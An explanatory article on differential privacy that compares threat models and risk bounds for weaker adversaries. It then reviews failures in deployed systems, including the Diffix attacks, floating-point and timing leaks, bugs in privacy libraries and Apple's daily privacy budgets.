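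## Is the assumed adversary too strong? Risk bounds for weaker ones

Attacks often fail even when the formal guarantee is very weak, and critics blame this mismatch on the assumption of an informed adversary, who knows every record in the dataset but one. Hardly anyone knows that much, so a publisher who adds enough noise to protect against such an adversary loses accuracy for little practical gain. If the publisher instead picks a large epsilon to keep the data useful, the guarantee looks worthless even if nobody knows how to attack the release.

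Some of these critics work on differential privacy themselves. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) calls this adversary "far too strong" to guide the choice of epsilon in many settings. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues, 2019) says the assumption "often vastly overapproximates the attackers' actual strength". Desfontaines adds in the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* that nobody would accept noise in democratic election results, and that hardly anyone thinks the exact count endangers voters' privacy.

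In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, a 2021 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Josep Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues count it as a strength that the definition assumes nothing about an intruder's background knowledge, but they object that strong protection makes data much less useful. They say that record-level data are likely to be of very little use to analysts with ε at 1 or below, and that at values as high as 14 "the privacy guarantee of DP completely fades away". They also cite an image classifier whose accuracy fell from 86% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2.

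A later study by Domingo-Ferrer, described in Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown*, found that trained models threaten privacy less than current discussions suggest. Some researchers have responded to these criticisms by writing a weaker adversary into the definition of differential privacy. Others have kept the definition and calculated what a particular adversary could achieve.

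### A referendum without noise

Desfontaines and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no referendum with more than ten million voters. No realistic adversary knows more than 99% of the votes, so at least 100,000 remain uncertain. The adversary's uncertainty about those votes can serve the same purpose as added noise.

Suppose each unknown vote is an independent coin toss. Their total then has a standard deviation of about 158, and Laplace noise with the same standard deviation would give an ε of about 0.009. An adversary who starts out 50% sure how one person voted would usually be between 49.8% and 50.2% sure after seeing the exact result. The chance of becoming more than 51% sure would be less than one in a million.

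Noiseless privacy, which researchers formalised in 2011, turns this idea into a definition. The publisher chooses a probability distribution over possible datasets and over what the adversary already knows, B. With an allowance for δ, the release M must satisfy, for every person i, any two possible values a and b of that person's record, and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S | B, Dᵢ = a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | B, Dᵢ = b] + δ.

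Here the probabilities come from both the randomness inside M and the records the adversary doesn't know. If B contains everyone else's record, the two definitions coincide. The referendum needs a δ above zero because a unanimous result would reveal every vote.

Correlated records are a problem here too. Suppose a last-minute scandal swings nearly everyone to "yes" or nearly everyone to "no", and the adversary doesn't know which. The exact result then shows how the target probably voted, so publishing it fails the test, even though the target's own vote hardly affects the result. As with Bob's family, a better-informed adversary who had followed the scandal would learn almost nothing.

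Bassily and colleagues tried to fix this by asking whether someone without the target's record could produce nearly the same output. Desfontaines and colleagues show that this definition can fail completely. If every record has an exact duplicate, anyone can restore the missing record from its copy, so publishing the whole dataset counts as perfectly private.

Their own solution requires the adversary's knowledge to be independent of the secret. For married couples who usually vote alike, the publisher could treat the two votes as one secret. Alternatively, the adversary may know one spouse's vote, and the publisher protects only whether the other spouse agreed. The rule is sensible, but someone has to notice the correlation before applying it.

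Another relaxation keeps the informed adversary but restricts which datasets are compared. Individual differential privacy, used by Soria-Comas, Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, compares the actual dataset with its neighbours and ignores all other pairs. A hospital publishing a median age could then scale the noise to its real patients, without allowing for an extreme dataset of 501 newborns and 500 centenarians. The researchers report significantly more useful data. However, the amount of noise now depends on confidential records, so it can itself reveal information.

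### Adversaries who add their own records

Adversaries with limited knowledge can also differ in how they got it. Desfontaines and colleagues call an adversary passive if they only learn some of the records, and active if they can choose them. Someone reading a clinical study is usually passive, but someone who can open fake accounts with an online service before it publishes usage statistics is active.

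The difference matters in their example of a referendum with 1,000 voters, each of whom votes "yes" with a probability of one in ten million. The organisers publish the number of "yes" votes only if it exceeds 100. A passive adversary who knows 100 of the votes will almost certainly see 100 "no" votes and no published result, and learns nothing. An active adversary casts those 100 votes as "yes", so one more "yes" takes the total over the threshold. The chance that it comes from any of the 899 voters other than the target is less than one in 10,000. If the adversary suspected the target of voting "yes", the presence or absence of a published result almost certainly reveals whether they did.

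With a plain count and independent votes, an adversary who can plant votes is no stronger than one who only knows some of them, because either can subtract the known votes from the total. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* proves the same for weighted sums and several kinds of average, provided that the adversary knows a fixed set of people's records. Suppressing small counts, however, is a reasonable defence against an adversary who only knows records, but a poor one against an adversary who can plant them.

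Assuming a weaker adversary does more harm to composition. If a court strikes out one ballot in the large referendum and the organisers publish a corrected total, a differencing attack, which subtracts one total from the other, reveals that vote, although each total alone reveals almost nothing. The other unknown votes are the same in both totals, so they cancel, whereas Laplace noise would not because it is drawn afresh for each release.

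Desfontaines and colleagues prove limits on what several noiseless releases leak together. But this example shows that no general rule can add the epsilons of the separate figures. A publisher who relies on the adversary's ignorance has to track what else is released about the same people, which the two hospitals that treated Alice couldn't do.

Some tasks can't be done privately even against a much weaker adversary. Websites often count distinct visitors with compact summaries called cardinality estimators, and merge the summaries from several days without counting anyone twice. The thesis shows that these summaries can't be private even against an extremely weak adversary, because they have to retain some trace of who has already visited to avoid double counting.

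### Describing the adversary first

Cummings and colleagues keep the definition of differential privacy and ask publishers to describe the attacks that worry them. Their taxonomy covers how the data and the target are chosen, the privacy unit, what the adversary can see, what they know about the population and the dataset, and what they want. It also requires a baseline and a measure of success. There is little research on many of the combinations that matter in practice.

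Cummings and colleagues apply it to synthetic birth records that Israel's Ministry of Health released in February 2024. The release represents about 166,000 single births from 2014, with six attributes such as the mother's age and the baby's weight, and has a total ε of 9.98. They consider three adversaries.

| Adversary | Knowledge of the original records | Possible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Health organisation | Complete records of its own members | Reconstruct other people's records |
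| Baby-goods retailer | Some columns, such as sex and birth date, inferred from purchases | Infer how many children a customer has had |
| Curious individual | None | Single out a neighbour or anyone else, or learn their attributes |

Even the health organisation knows far less than the informed adversary. But depending on the privacy unit, the guarantee could be weaker than the headline figure suggests. If it covers one birth, a mother who had two single births in 2014 has an ε of 19.96.

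The designers capped ε at 10 partly because it was in the middle of the range used in earlier deployments. Cummings and colleagues object that those deployments involved very different data, so it is unclear what protection carries over. They recommend calculating or running the listed attacks, though they don't do so for the birth data. They prove that protection against reconstruction by an informed adversary also limits a curious individual who knows only the general distribution of the data; the reverse doesn't hold.

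### A bound that starts from the baseline

Balle and colleagues, who studied reconstruction by informed adversaries, also proposed a measure called reconstruction robustness, which limits the probability that an adversary reconstructs the unknown record to within a chosen error. For a release with ε-differential privacy, the limit is e^ε times the probability that the best guess made without the release would succeed. At ε = 10, the limit is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, if that baseline probability is higher than about one in 22,000.

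Swanberg and colleagues prove a better limit. If a guess has probability p of succeeding without the release, then after an ε-differentially private release it succeeds with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

For one target, this is the limit on the odds rewritten as a probability. "Success" can mean an exact match, a close approximation or one correct attribute, and p changes accordingly. The baseline also depends on the guess the adversary actually makes. If the adversary correctly reconstructs a very unusual record, how easy an ordinary record would have been to guess doesn't affect the baseline.

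| ε | Baseline 1 in 1,000 | Baseline 1 in a million | Baseline 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1 in 368,000 | 1 in 368 million |
| 4 | 5.2% | 1 in 18,300 | 1 in 18 million |
| 10 | 95.7% | 2.2% | 1 in 45,400 |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% | 33% |

These figures help explain why the reconstruction attacks on trained models failed, since the baseline chance of guessing a whole photograph may be far below one in a billion.

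The bound extends to many targets at once. Suppose an adversary wants the last digit of 100 patients' phone numbers. Random guessing gets about 10 right. At ε = 1, the formula limits each guess's chance of success to 23.2%, and the adversary is no more likely to reach any given number of correct digits than 100 independent flips of a coin with that bias are to produce that many heads. The adversary can therefore expect at most about 23 correct digits and has less than a 5% chance of getting more than 30. The proof takes the patients one at a time and shows that the limit holds for each patient even if the adversary has learned the digits of all the earlier ones.

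That step requires the targets to be independent, so it doesn't apply to Bob and his relatives. Swanberg and colleagues make the stronger claim that correlation breaks the standard guarantee itself, but it does not under the causal reading of Tschantz and colleagues.

Some other conditions are milder. The measure of success must be a count of the people the adversary gets right, with each person scored as either right or wrong. The publisher must also know the true baseline, which is often the hardest part. The adversary may know, or even choose, every non-target record. A δ above zero adds at most δ times the number of targets to the probability of any given level of success, so for 100 targets and δ = 10⁻⁵ it adds at most 0.1 percentage points.

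### Passwords, names and table columns

Swanberg and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters for language models fine-tuned on private text. They compared random nine-digit numbers, nine-digit passwords that people choose, and names in the Enron e-mails. A few passwords are very popular, "123456789" above all, and a name is often easy to guess from the surrounding text. They measured leakage as the increase in the adversary's success divided by the largest possible increase.

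| Secret | Largest ε that keeps this measure at or below 5% for the most guessable value |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an e-mail | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | 0.25 |

At ε = 1, the bound is 24% for the most popular password and far below 5% for a typical one. At ε = 10, it is close to 100% for the most popular password and the most predictable name, and negligible for a random number. Researchers who test models only with random secrets will therefore badly underestimate what the guarantee allows for common ones. The figure of 0.25, however, depends heavily on the assumed popularity of passwords. It implies that the most common password has a probability of roughly 18%, so an adversary would gain little from the model.

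Swanberg and colleagues then attacked a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned with DP-SGD on 100 artificial secrets. To make the attack feasible, they shrank each distribution to ten possible values, so the "passwords" in this test were single made-up tokens. The adversary saw the finished model, knew the distribution and picked the most probable value. For comparison, they calculated the best possible attack on an idealised version of the training, in which the adversary sees the total leak from every step.

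For equally likely secrets, the bound almost matched the success of this ideal attack. For passwords and names it was somewhat higher, so there is room for a tighter bound. The attack on the real model fell well short of the ideal one at ε = 10 but came close at ε = 1 and ε = 100. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the attack used only the final model, which may no longer retain secrets from early in training.

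The bound appears less useful for tables. The researchers drew 100 artificial records from a statistical model of the American Community Survey and another 100 from a model of emergency calls to the San Francisco fire department. They published noisy counts for combinations of three attributes. The adversary knew every column except one and tried to fill it in. For the sex column in the survey data at ε = 1, guessing from the other columns was right 56% of the time and the attack was right 65% of the time. The bound, at 95% confidence, was 84%.

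For most columns, the bound allowed the adversary to get at least 80 of the 100 records right, mainly because people's attributes are easy to guess. At ε = 3, the attack did no better than guessing when more than five columns were missing. The attack recovered whole columns from exact counts, so it is not weak in general. Swanberg and colleagues suspect that it handles noise poorly, and a better attack might come closer to the bound.

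### What the adversary knew already

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, argue that reconstruction robustness is the wrong measure of leakage because it is a success rate, which includes what the adversary knew beforehand. They demonstrate this with an attack that does not use the release. The attack learns from separate records how race relates to other attributes in census data, and how ethnicity relates to them in Texas hospital data, then fills in the target's missing value. Reconstruction robustness gives a risk of 0.81 for the census data and 0.73 for the hospital data, although the true leakage is zero in both cases.

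Their alternative, reconstruction advantage, compares two success rates. One is the adversary's success when the release used the target's record. The other is the success of the same attack when the release used a different, randomly drawn record in its place. With δ = 0, they prove that the difference is at most

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) · (1 − κ),

where κ is the probability that two randomly drawn records are identical. This holds whatever the adversary knows about the target. If the adversary knows nothing specific about the target and all values are equally likely, a tighter version gives the same result as the formula from Swanberg and colleagues after subtracting the baseline.

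Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also report attacks that exceed the proven limits on reconstruction robustness. In one, the adversary has to pick the missing training image from eight candidates and knows which digit it shows. The attack exceeds the limit because the limit used a baseline of one in eight, as if the adversary didn't know the digit. Knowing it leaves fewer candidates and raises the baseline. Swanberg and colleagues include such knowledge in p, so their bound still applies. The attack remains a practical warning, because it is easy to calculate a baseline for an adversary who knows less than the real one.

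The papers disagree more deeply about which baseline to subtract when measuring the adversary's gain. Swanberg and colleagues compare the adversary with someone who has no release, as do Kulynych and colleagues. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues compare the adversary with someone who has a release that left the target out. The choice makes little difference if everyone already knows the distribution of the data. But if an insurer learns for the first time from the release that smoking is linked to lung disease, this counts as a gain about Alice only in the comparison with no release. The comparison with a release that omitted her is closer to what differential privacy promises. Swanberg and colleagues list adversaries with imperfect knowledge of the distribution as a problem for future work.

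The papers also differ over how much detail about the noise to use. Kulynych and colleagues start from the whole curve f, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for every false positive rate in membership inference. They prove that re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction all have the same limit:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

An adversary who would succeed 1% of the time without seeing the output can succeed with it no more often than the best membership test detects members at a 1% false positive rate. A single pair of ε and δ only roughly describes how this detection rate varies with the false positive rate, and usually overstates the risk.

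For the state-level data from the 2020 census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard calculation allows an adversary to gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues get at most 52. The difference is even larger for rare secrets. Normally distributed noise that gives the same 52 points would limit an adversary with a baseline of one in 10,000 to a success rate of about 1.1%, while the formula based on ε alone allows 80%. (The paper reports a gain below 0.001 percentage points for a disease with that prevalence, which its formula doesn't support.)

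More precise accounting also improves accuracy. With it, Kulynych and colleagues could use about 20% less noise for the same risk, which raised accuracy in one text-classification task from 52% to 70%. Swanberg and colleagues report that a version of their own bound that uses the curve is substantially tighter still for a single target.

### Is an epsilon of 10 acceptable?

Many developers of machine-learning models aim for an ε of 10 or less, though no derivation supports that figure. Swanberg and colleagues quote a description of it as an "undocumented but still widely used goal". The cap on the Israeli birth data shows how such a figure spreads from one project to the next.

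At ε = 10, differential privacy is close to worthless as a guarantee for ordinary personal facts. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show that an informed adversary's belief can rise the most when it starts at a probability of 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). In this worst case, the belief rises from 38% to 62% at ε = 1, and from 0.7% to 99.3% at ε = 10.

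Yet a release with ε = 10 may be much safer than that. Suppose a publisher adds Laplace noise to the total weekly working hours of a group, and an informed adversary considers every whole number from 0 to 100 equally likely for the target. At ε = 10 the average error is 10 hours. An analysis of this kind of release by Guerra-Balboa and colleagues implies that the adversary can name the exact figure only about 5.8% of the time, although the general bound allows 99.5%. The adversary can get within five hours more than 40% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

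The method of adding noise can matter as much as the value of ε. In one scheme for collecting data from phones, each person sends a list with a yes-or-no entry for every possible answer. The entry for the true answer is "yes" only half the time, however large ε is. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that an adversary with no specific knowledge of the target can gain at most 50 percentage points from this list. Randomised response has no such limit, because the probability that it sends the true answer approaches 1 as ε grows.

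The rule of thumb is therefore too loose for a diagnosis or a popular password and stricter than necessary for a random nine-digit number. A publisher would do better to list the secrets at stake, estimate how easily an outsider could guess each one, and calculate the risk from the actual noise. Swanberg and colleagues caution against using such calculations to justify weaker protection in general, because the assumptions behind the calculations may not hold. The calculation also has to cover every release about the same people. After a second release at ε = 10, the total ε is 20, and the limit for a one-in-a-million secret rises from 2.2% to 99.8%.

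## Deployed systems: failures that the threat model leaves out

Risk calculations based on epsilon assume that the software behind a release does what the proof requires. The software may instead add the wrong noise or reveal something besides its output. The stated epsilon may also cover only part of what a person contributed. Some commercial products have no epsilon and rely on noise that their designers consider sufficient.

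### Diffix

Diffix, a product of Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and adds noise to the answers, but it isn't differentially private. It allowed unlimited queries with little noise. According to Aircloak, the French data protection authority found that it met EU legal requirements for anonymity.

The designers had planned for the obvious attacks. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), every condition in a query, such as "sex is male", adds two layers of noise. The static layer depends only on the condition, so repeating the query gives the same noise and averaging the answers doesn't remove it. The dynamic layer also depends on exactly which people the answer covers, which is meant to stop differencing attacks.

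From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks on test copies of real datasets. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* describes the winning attack, which used linear programming to work out which loans from a Czech bank had a certain status. The attack needed counts over random-looking groups of clients, but Aircloak's system would have added a layer of noise for each client listed in a query. Cohen and Nissim therefore selected clients by arithmetic on their client numbers, for example by doubling the number, raising it to the power 0.7 and testing one digit of the result.

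They attacked four ranges of client numbers, which contained between 73 and 142 loans each. Using 3,500 queries per range, they recovered every value despite noise with a standard deviation of 4. The attack required knowing the client numbers, but in a simulation they could recover most of these too, finding 11 of the 12 clients in one range with no false positives. Laplace noise of the same size would have an ε of about 0.35 per answer, so a differentially private system would have counted a total ε of more than 1,200 for each range.

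*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses the dynamic noise itself. Suppose the adversary knows that Farid is the only man in postcode 4053 born on 9 November 1958. The adversary asks how many men in 4053 do not have diabetes, then asks again leaving out anyone born on that date. If Farid has diabetes, both questions cover the same people. If he doesn't, the first covers one more person, but the noise hides that difference.

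The adversary now adds a pointless condition to both questions, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults, which adds new noise to the answers. If both questions cover the same people, the new noise is identical in both answers and cancels when the adversary subtracts one from the other; otherwise it doesn't. The adversary tries ten such conditions, and if the difference between the two answers hardly changes, Farid has diabetes.

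On four datasets, the attack correctly inferred a yes-or-no secret for between 87% and 97% of all records, with a median of 304 queries per person. The adversary knew between 6 and 40 other attributes of each target. A faster version needed at most 32 queries and was right 91.7% of the time, but worked on only 55.4% of people. The attack did equally well when the researchers replaced the secrets in one dataset with random values, so it did not rely on correlations in the data. The researchers tested it on their own implementation of the published design, not on the product.

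Diffix was weak because its designers had no proof covering every way a well-informed analyst could combine answers, not because they assumed an ignorant adversary. Gadotti and colleagues quote the designers' claim to protect against an analyst who has the whole dataset except the secret column, which is close to the informed adversary.

Aircloak said two teams had succeeded in its contest and that it had fixed both problems. The later design in *Diffix Elm* (2022) no longer lets analysts choose which people a count includes. Gadotti and colleagues still think systems without a formal guarantee can be useful if the operator also identifies its users, watches for suspicious series of queries and makes large numbers of queries slow or expensive.

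### Noise in the last digits

Systems that claim differential privacy can fail because computers can't store most numbers exactly. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) explains the problem with a simple case. If the noise added to a count were always an even number, an odd result would show that the true count was odd, no matter how large the noise was, so an adversary deciding between 129 and 130 diabetes patients would always be right.

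Software that adds Laplace noise can reveal the true count because of rounding. It usually takes a random number between 0 and 1 from an evenly spaced list, applies a logarithm and multiplies by the noise scale. Rounding at each step leaves gaps, so some values never occur. The gaps fall in different places when the true count is 129 than when it is 130. If a published figure is possible with only one of those counts, it reveals which one is true, usually through digits too far after the decimal point for anyone to look at.

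At ε = 10⁻⁶, an adversary should learn practically nothing from a single answer, but in Mironov's tests one answer was enough to rule out one of two neighbouring datasets almost 40% of the time. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available had the flaw. Against one of them, PINQ, he reconstructed a database of 18,000 text records by asking how many records began with each character, ruling out impossible counts and moving on to the next character. This took fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 10⁻⁶.

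Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't solve the problem, because two true answers can differ by less than the rounding step. Mironov's fix, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise first and then rounds the result to a multiple of roughly the noise scale. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) used a program to calculate the exact probability of every output. This proved that an implementation of the fix satisfies differential privacy and confirmed that the ordinary Laplace method does not. Both results are for 16-bit numbers, whereas the systems Mironov attacked used 64-bit numbers.

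Rounding can also make the noise too small. In another of Mironov's examples, a program adds up a long list of numbers in order, and raising the first number by 1 changes the computed sum by 129. The increase moves the running total into a range where the computer stores numbers less precisely, so rounding discards all the later, tiny entries. Noise designed for a change of 1 would be 129 times too small.

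Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended Mironov's attack to normally distributed noise, including the noise in DP-SGD. With access to the noisy gradients, they could identify which of two batches a training step had used, with a success rate of up to 92.56%. But the attack needs the batches to be quite different. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found that it did no better than guessing when the two batches differed in one record drawn from the same distribution.

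Fu and Wang found a more serious flaw in systems where several servers compute a statistic together so that none of them sees the data. These servers typically store numbers as multiples of a small fixed step. Many protocols draw noise of a standard size and then multiply it by a public factor. If the factor is 4, the noise is always a multiple of four steps, and the last two binary digits of the published result are those of the true answer. A smaller ε requires more noise, which means a larger factor and wider gaps between the possible noise values, so a publisher who lowers ε for safety makes the leak worse.

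The researchers listed six published protocols with this flaw and tested two systems, Orchard and DP-BREM⁺. On Orchard, the adversary had to tell whether a randomly chosen user was in the data, and succeeded almost every time when each released value had an ε of 0.5 or less. On DP-BREM⁺, which trains a model across many clients, the attack was always right once the factor reached 2. The claimed total ε of about 1 should have limited its accuracy to about 73%.

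Fu and Wang attacked their own implementations of the protocols, not systems in use, because the published code for both systems leaves out the noise protocol described in the papers (Orchard's prototype adds a single random bit instead). Their replacement for the flawed method draws whole numbers of steps directly, which leaves no gaps, and runs at least 190 times faster.

### Answers that take longer

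An adversary who can send queries can also measure how long the answers take. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) cites work by Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, who showed that an analyst can write a query whose running time reveals whether a record is present. At the hospital, the query might count patients with diabetes but run a long calculation whenever it reaches a diabetic man born on 9 November 1958. A slow answer reveals Farid's diagnosis, because noise on the count doesn't hide the delay.

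The usual defence is to make every query take the same time. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes a system that predicts how long a query will take and delays the answer until then. If the query overruns, the system raises its prediction. Even if every record takes the same time to process, the total time still reveals the number of records. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the output and the running time together to satisfy differential privacy.

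The time a system takes to draw the noise can also reveal the noise's size. To avoid the problem with decimal digits, some libraries draw whole-number noise by a method similar to tossing a coin until it lands heads, with larger noise taking more tosses. Jin and colleagues found that the average time rose steadily with the size of the noise in Google's library and in the code from a research paper. An adversary who could infer the exact size of the noise from the time taken could narrow the true answer to at most two possibilities.

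Their full attack is less convincing. They published a noisy total of people's credit and tried to tell whether one person's credit was 5,000 or 0. Using timing, they were right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1 and as much as 99.65% of the time at larger values, up to ε = 10. But an adversary who ignored timing and picked whichever possible total was closer to the published figure would be right 69.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10, so the experiment doesn't show that timing helped. Padding the running time, which they recommend, added only about 10% to it in their test.

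Timing attacks matter for query systems and for software on shared computers, but not for a table published once, since its readers can't time the calculation.

### Mistakes in the code

Ordinary programming errors may be a bigger problem than either of these. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes a privacy audit that exposed such an error in a new method for training neural networks. The paper introducing the method had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, a value about 30 times lower than in earlier work.

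Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the MNIST handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. Their test for the extra image had a true positive rate of 4.922% and a false positive rate of 0.174%, so ε was almost certainly above 2.79. The training code had divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other projects.

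Training 200,000 models is impractical for most software. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) instead run the program on one dataset and record the output of every noisy step. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset but force the noisy steps to give the same outputs. Anything outside those steps that still changes must depend directly on the private data. They also check whether the inputs to each noisy step differ between the two runs by more than the program assumes.

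They applied this to 12 open-source libraries and report 13 violations of the privacy guarantee. These are some of the errors:

| Library | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then uses the original data anyway | One extreme record can have an unlimited effect |
| Synthcity | Sets the noise to zero under some settings | Publishes exact values |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy calculations on a column but counts one | The true ε for that step is twice the reported one |
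| dpmm | Takes the range of possible values from the data | One unusually large value shows up in the output |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records in training | Leaks the dataset's size, mainly a concern for small datasets |

Some errors don't hurt privacy, such as one in SmartNoise SQL that only made the reported privacy loss higher than necessary. Cebere and colleagues also tested parts of Google's, OpenDP's and several other libraries and found no problems in those parts.

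### What the stated epsilon covers

A privacy claim can mislead even when the software works correctly. Apple's phones and computers add noise to data about things like emoji use before sending it to the company, with a limit on the privacy loss per day. Because the limit resets every day, it doesn't cap the total loss. If a phone answers the same yes-or-no question every day and reports the truth with 73.1% probability (ε = 1), anyone who can link 30 daily reports to that phone can take the majority answer and be right more than 99% of the time. This exposes lasting habits, though a one-off event remains fairly well hidden.

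*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple could also change the daily limit without anyone noticing. In a test version of iOS 11, the ε per emoji record had risen from 1 to 2 and the number of records per report from 1 to 10. Across all types of data, the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29. The researchers praised Apple for using differential privacy at all, but asked it to publish its code and let users control the rate of loss.

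A privacy unit smaller than a person has a similar effect, as with the patient who visited the hospital twelve times. DP-BREM⁺, for example, protects single training records, although each client contributes many. The adversary can't tell whether any one message or hospital visit was in the data, but may well learn what a person's messages have in common or that the person visits the hospital every week. Cebere and colleagues add that many libraries are unclear about which convention for neighbouring datasets they use, so programmers may combine incompatible methods.

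When only the fine-tuning of a model is differentially private, epsilon doesn't cover the data the model was originally trained on. Suppose the hospital takes a language model that a company trained on internet text and fine-tunes it on patient records at ε = 1. The definition compares models fine-tuned with and without Farid's record. The original training data are the same in both cases, so the guarantee doesn't protect them. If Farid once described his diabetes on a public forum and the post was in that data, the model could repeat it and the hospital's claim of ε = 1 would still be correct.

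This is a realistic concern, since some models in Wen and Li's tests could identify interviewees using only what the models had learned in training. A publisher could avoid the gap by pretraining only on data without personal information, though such data are hard to find at the scale language models need. At the least, the publisher should say that epsilon applies only to the fine-tuning data.

### Who sees the original data

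In the central model, which most of the hospital examples use, one organisation holds everyone's records and adds noise to what it publishes. Differential privacy then protects people from readers of the output, but not from a dishonest employee, a hacker who copies the database or a court that orders the organisation to hand it over.

In the local model, each person's device adds noise to their data before sending it, so the organisation never receives the true data, but its estimates have much larger errors. Suppose each of the hospital's 1,000 patients reports their true diabetes status with probability 73.1% and the opposite otherwise. The hospital can correct for the false answers on average, but its estimate of the total still has a standard deviation of about 30, compared with 1.4 in the central model.

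| Model | Who could see a person's true data | Standard deviation, 1,000 people | Standard deviation, 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The organisation | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Local | Nobody else | 30 | 960 |
| Several servers computing together | The servers, if enough of them collude | About 1.4 | About 1.4 |

These figures are for a yes-or-no count at ε = 1. An error of 960 is tolerable in a count of 130,000 out of a million, so the local model suits companies that measure common behaviour among very many users. It is much worse for rare conditions and small hospitals. In the shuffled model, an intermediary mixes up the reports before the organisation sees them, which reduces the error, but not to the level of the central model.

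The third option is nearly as accurate as the central model, and Fu and Wang report that Apple has combined it with differential privacy for photo data since iOS 17. If each server adds a share of the noise, however, servers that collude can subtract their own shares, so three out of ten could remove about 30% of the noise. The servers can instead draw the noise jointly, so that no server knows any of it, but with the older protocols a single draw took about 19 seconds in Fu and Wang's tests. Joint drawing is also where they found the flaw that reveals the last digits.

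### Israel's birth data

The Israeli Ministry of Health's 2024 release of birth records avoids several of these problems. It is a single file of synthetic records about one year's births, so nobody can send it queries or time its answers, and it has no privacy budget that renews each day. Its privacy still depends on correct software and a trustworthy ministry, since the ministry keeps the original records.

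Cummings and colleagues published their list of possible adversaries after the release. The cap on ε came partly from earlier deployments, so the list is better read as a later explanation of the cap than as the original reason for it.

Their taxonomy also lists the kinds of access an adversary might have, from tampering with the computation to seeing nothing. It has no entry for measuring running times, for bugs or for breaking into the ministry's own database. Running times hardly matter for a one-off file, but a query system that used the same list would need to add timing measurement to it.

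### Which failures come to light

Outsiders mostly find failures in systems that the publisher lets them examine. Aircloak gave contestants its documentation and complete copies of the data. The missing noise could be traced by Tramèr and colleagues, who say the analysis would have been much harder without the code that the method's developers had released. Researchers could get some of Apple's settings only by using a phone with its security restrictions removed. A company that publishes neither code nor parameters may have no known failures because nobody could check.

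The published counts are not failure rates either. Cebere and colleagues chose well-known Python libraries that run on a single computer, and stopped testing each implementation at the first error. The 13 violations they found show that such errors are common in this kind of software, but not how many remain or how many actual releases they affected.

Small errors are particularly easy to miss. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) describes a bug in a synthetic data program that made the true ε about twice the claimed one. An expert had found it by reading the code, and only a very precise audit could detect it automatically. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), standard audits of software with a claimed ε of 1.27 missed the error even when the true value was as high as 2.17. A better statistical method detected it once the true value reached 1.57.

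Researchers carried out all the attacks described here on test data, public datasets or their own copies of a system. These attacks prove that an adversary could have broken the protection, which is enough reason to fix it. We can't tell from them whether anyone has done so to harm a real person.
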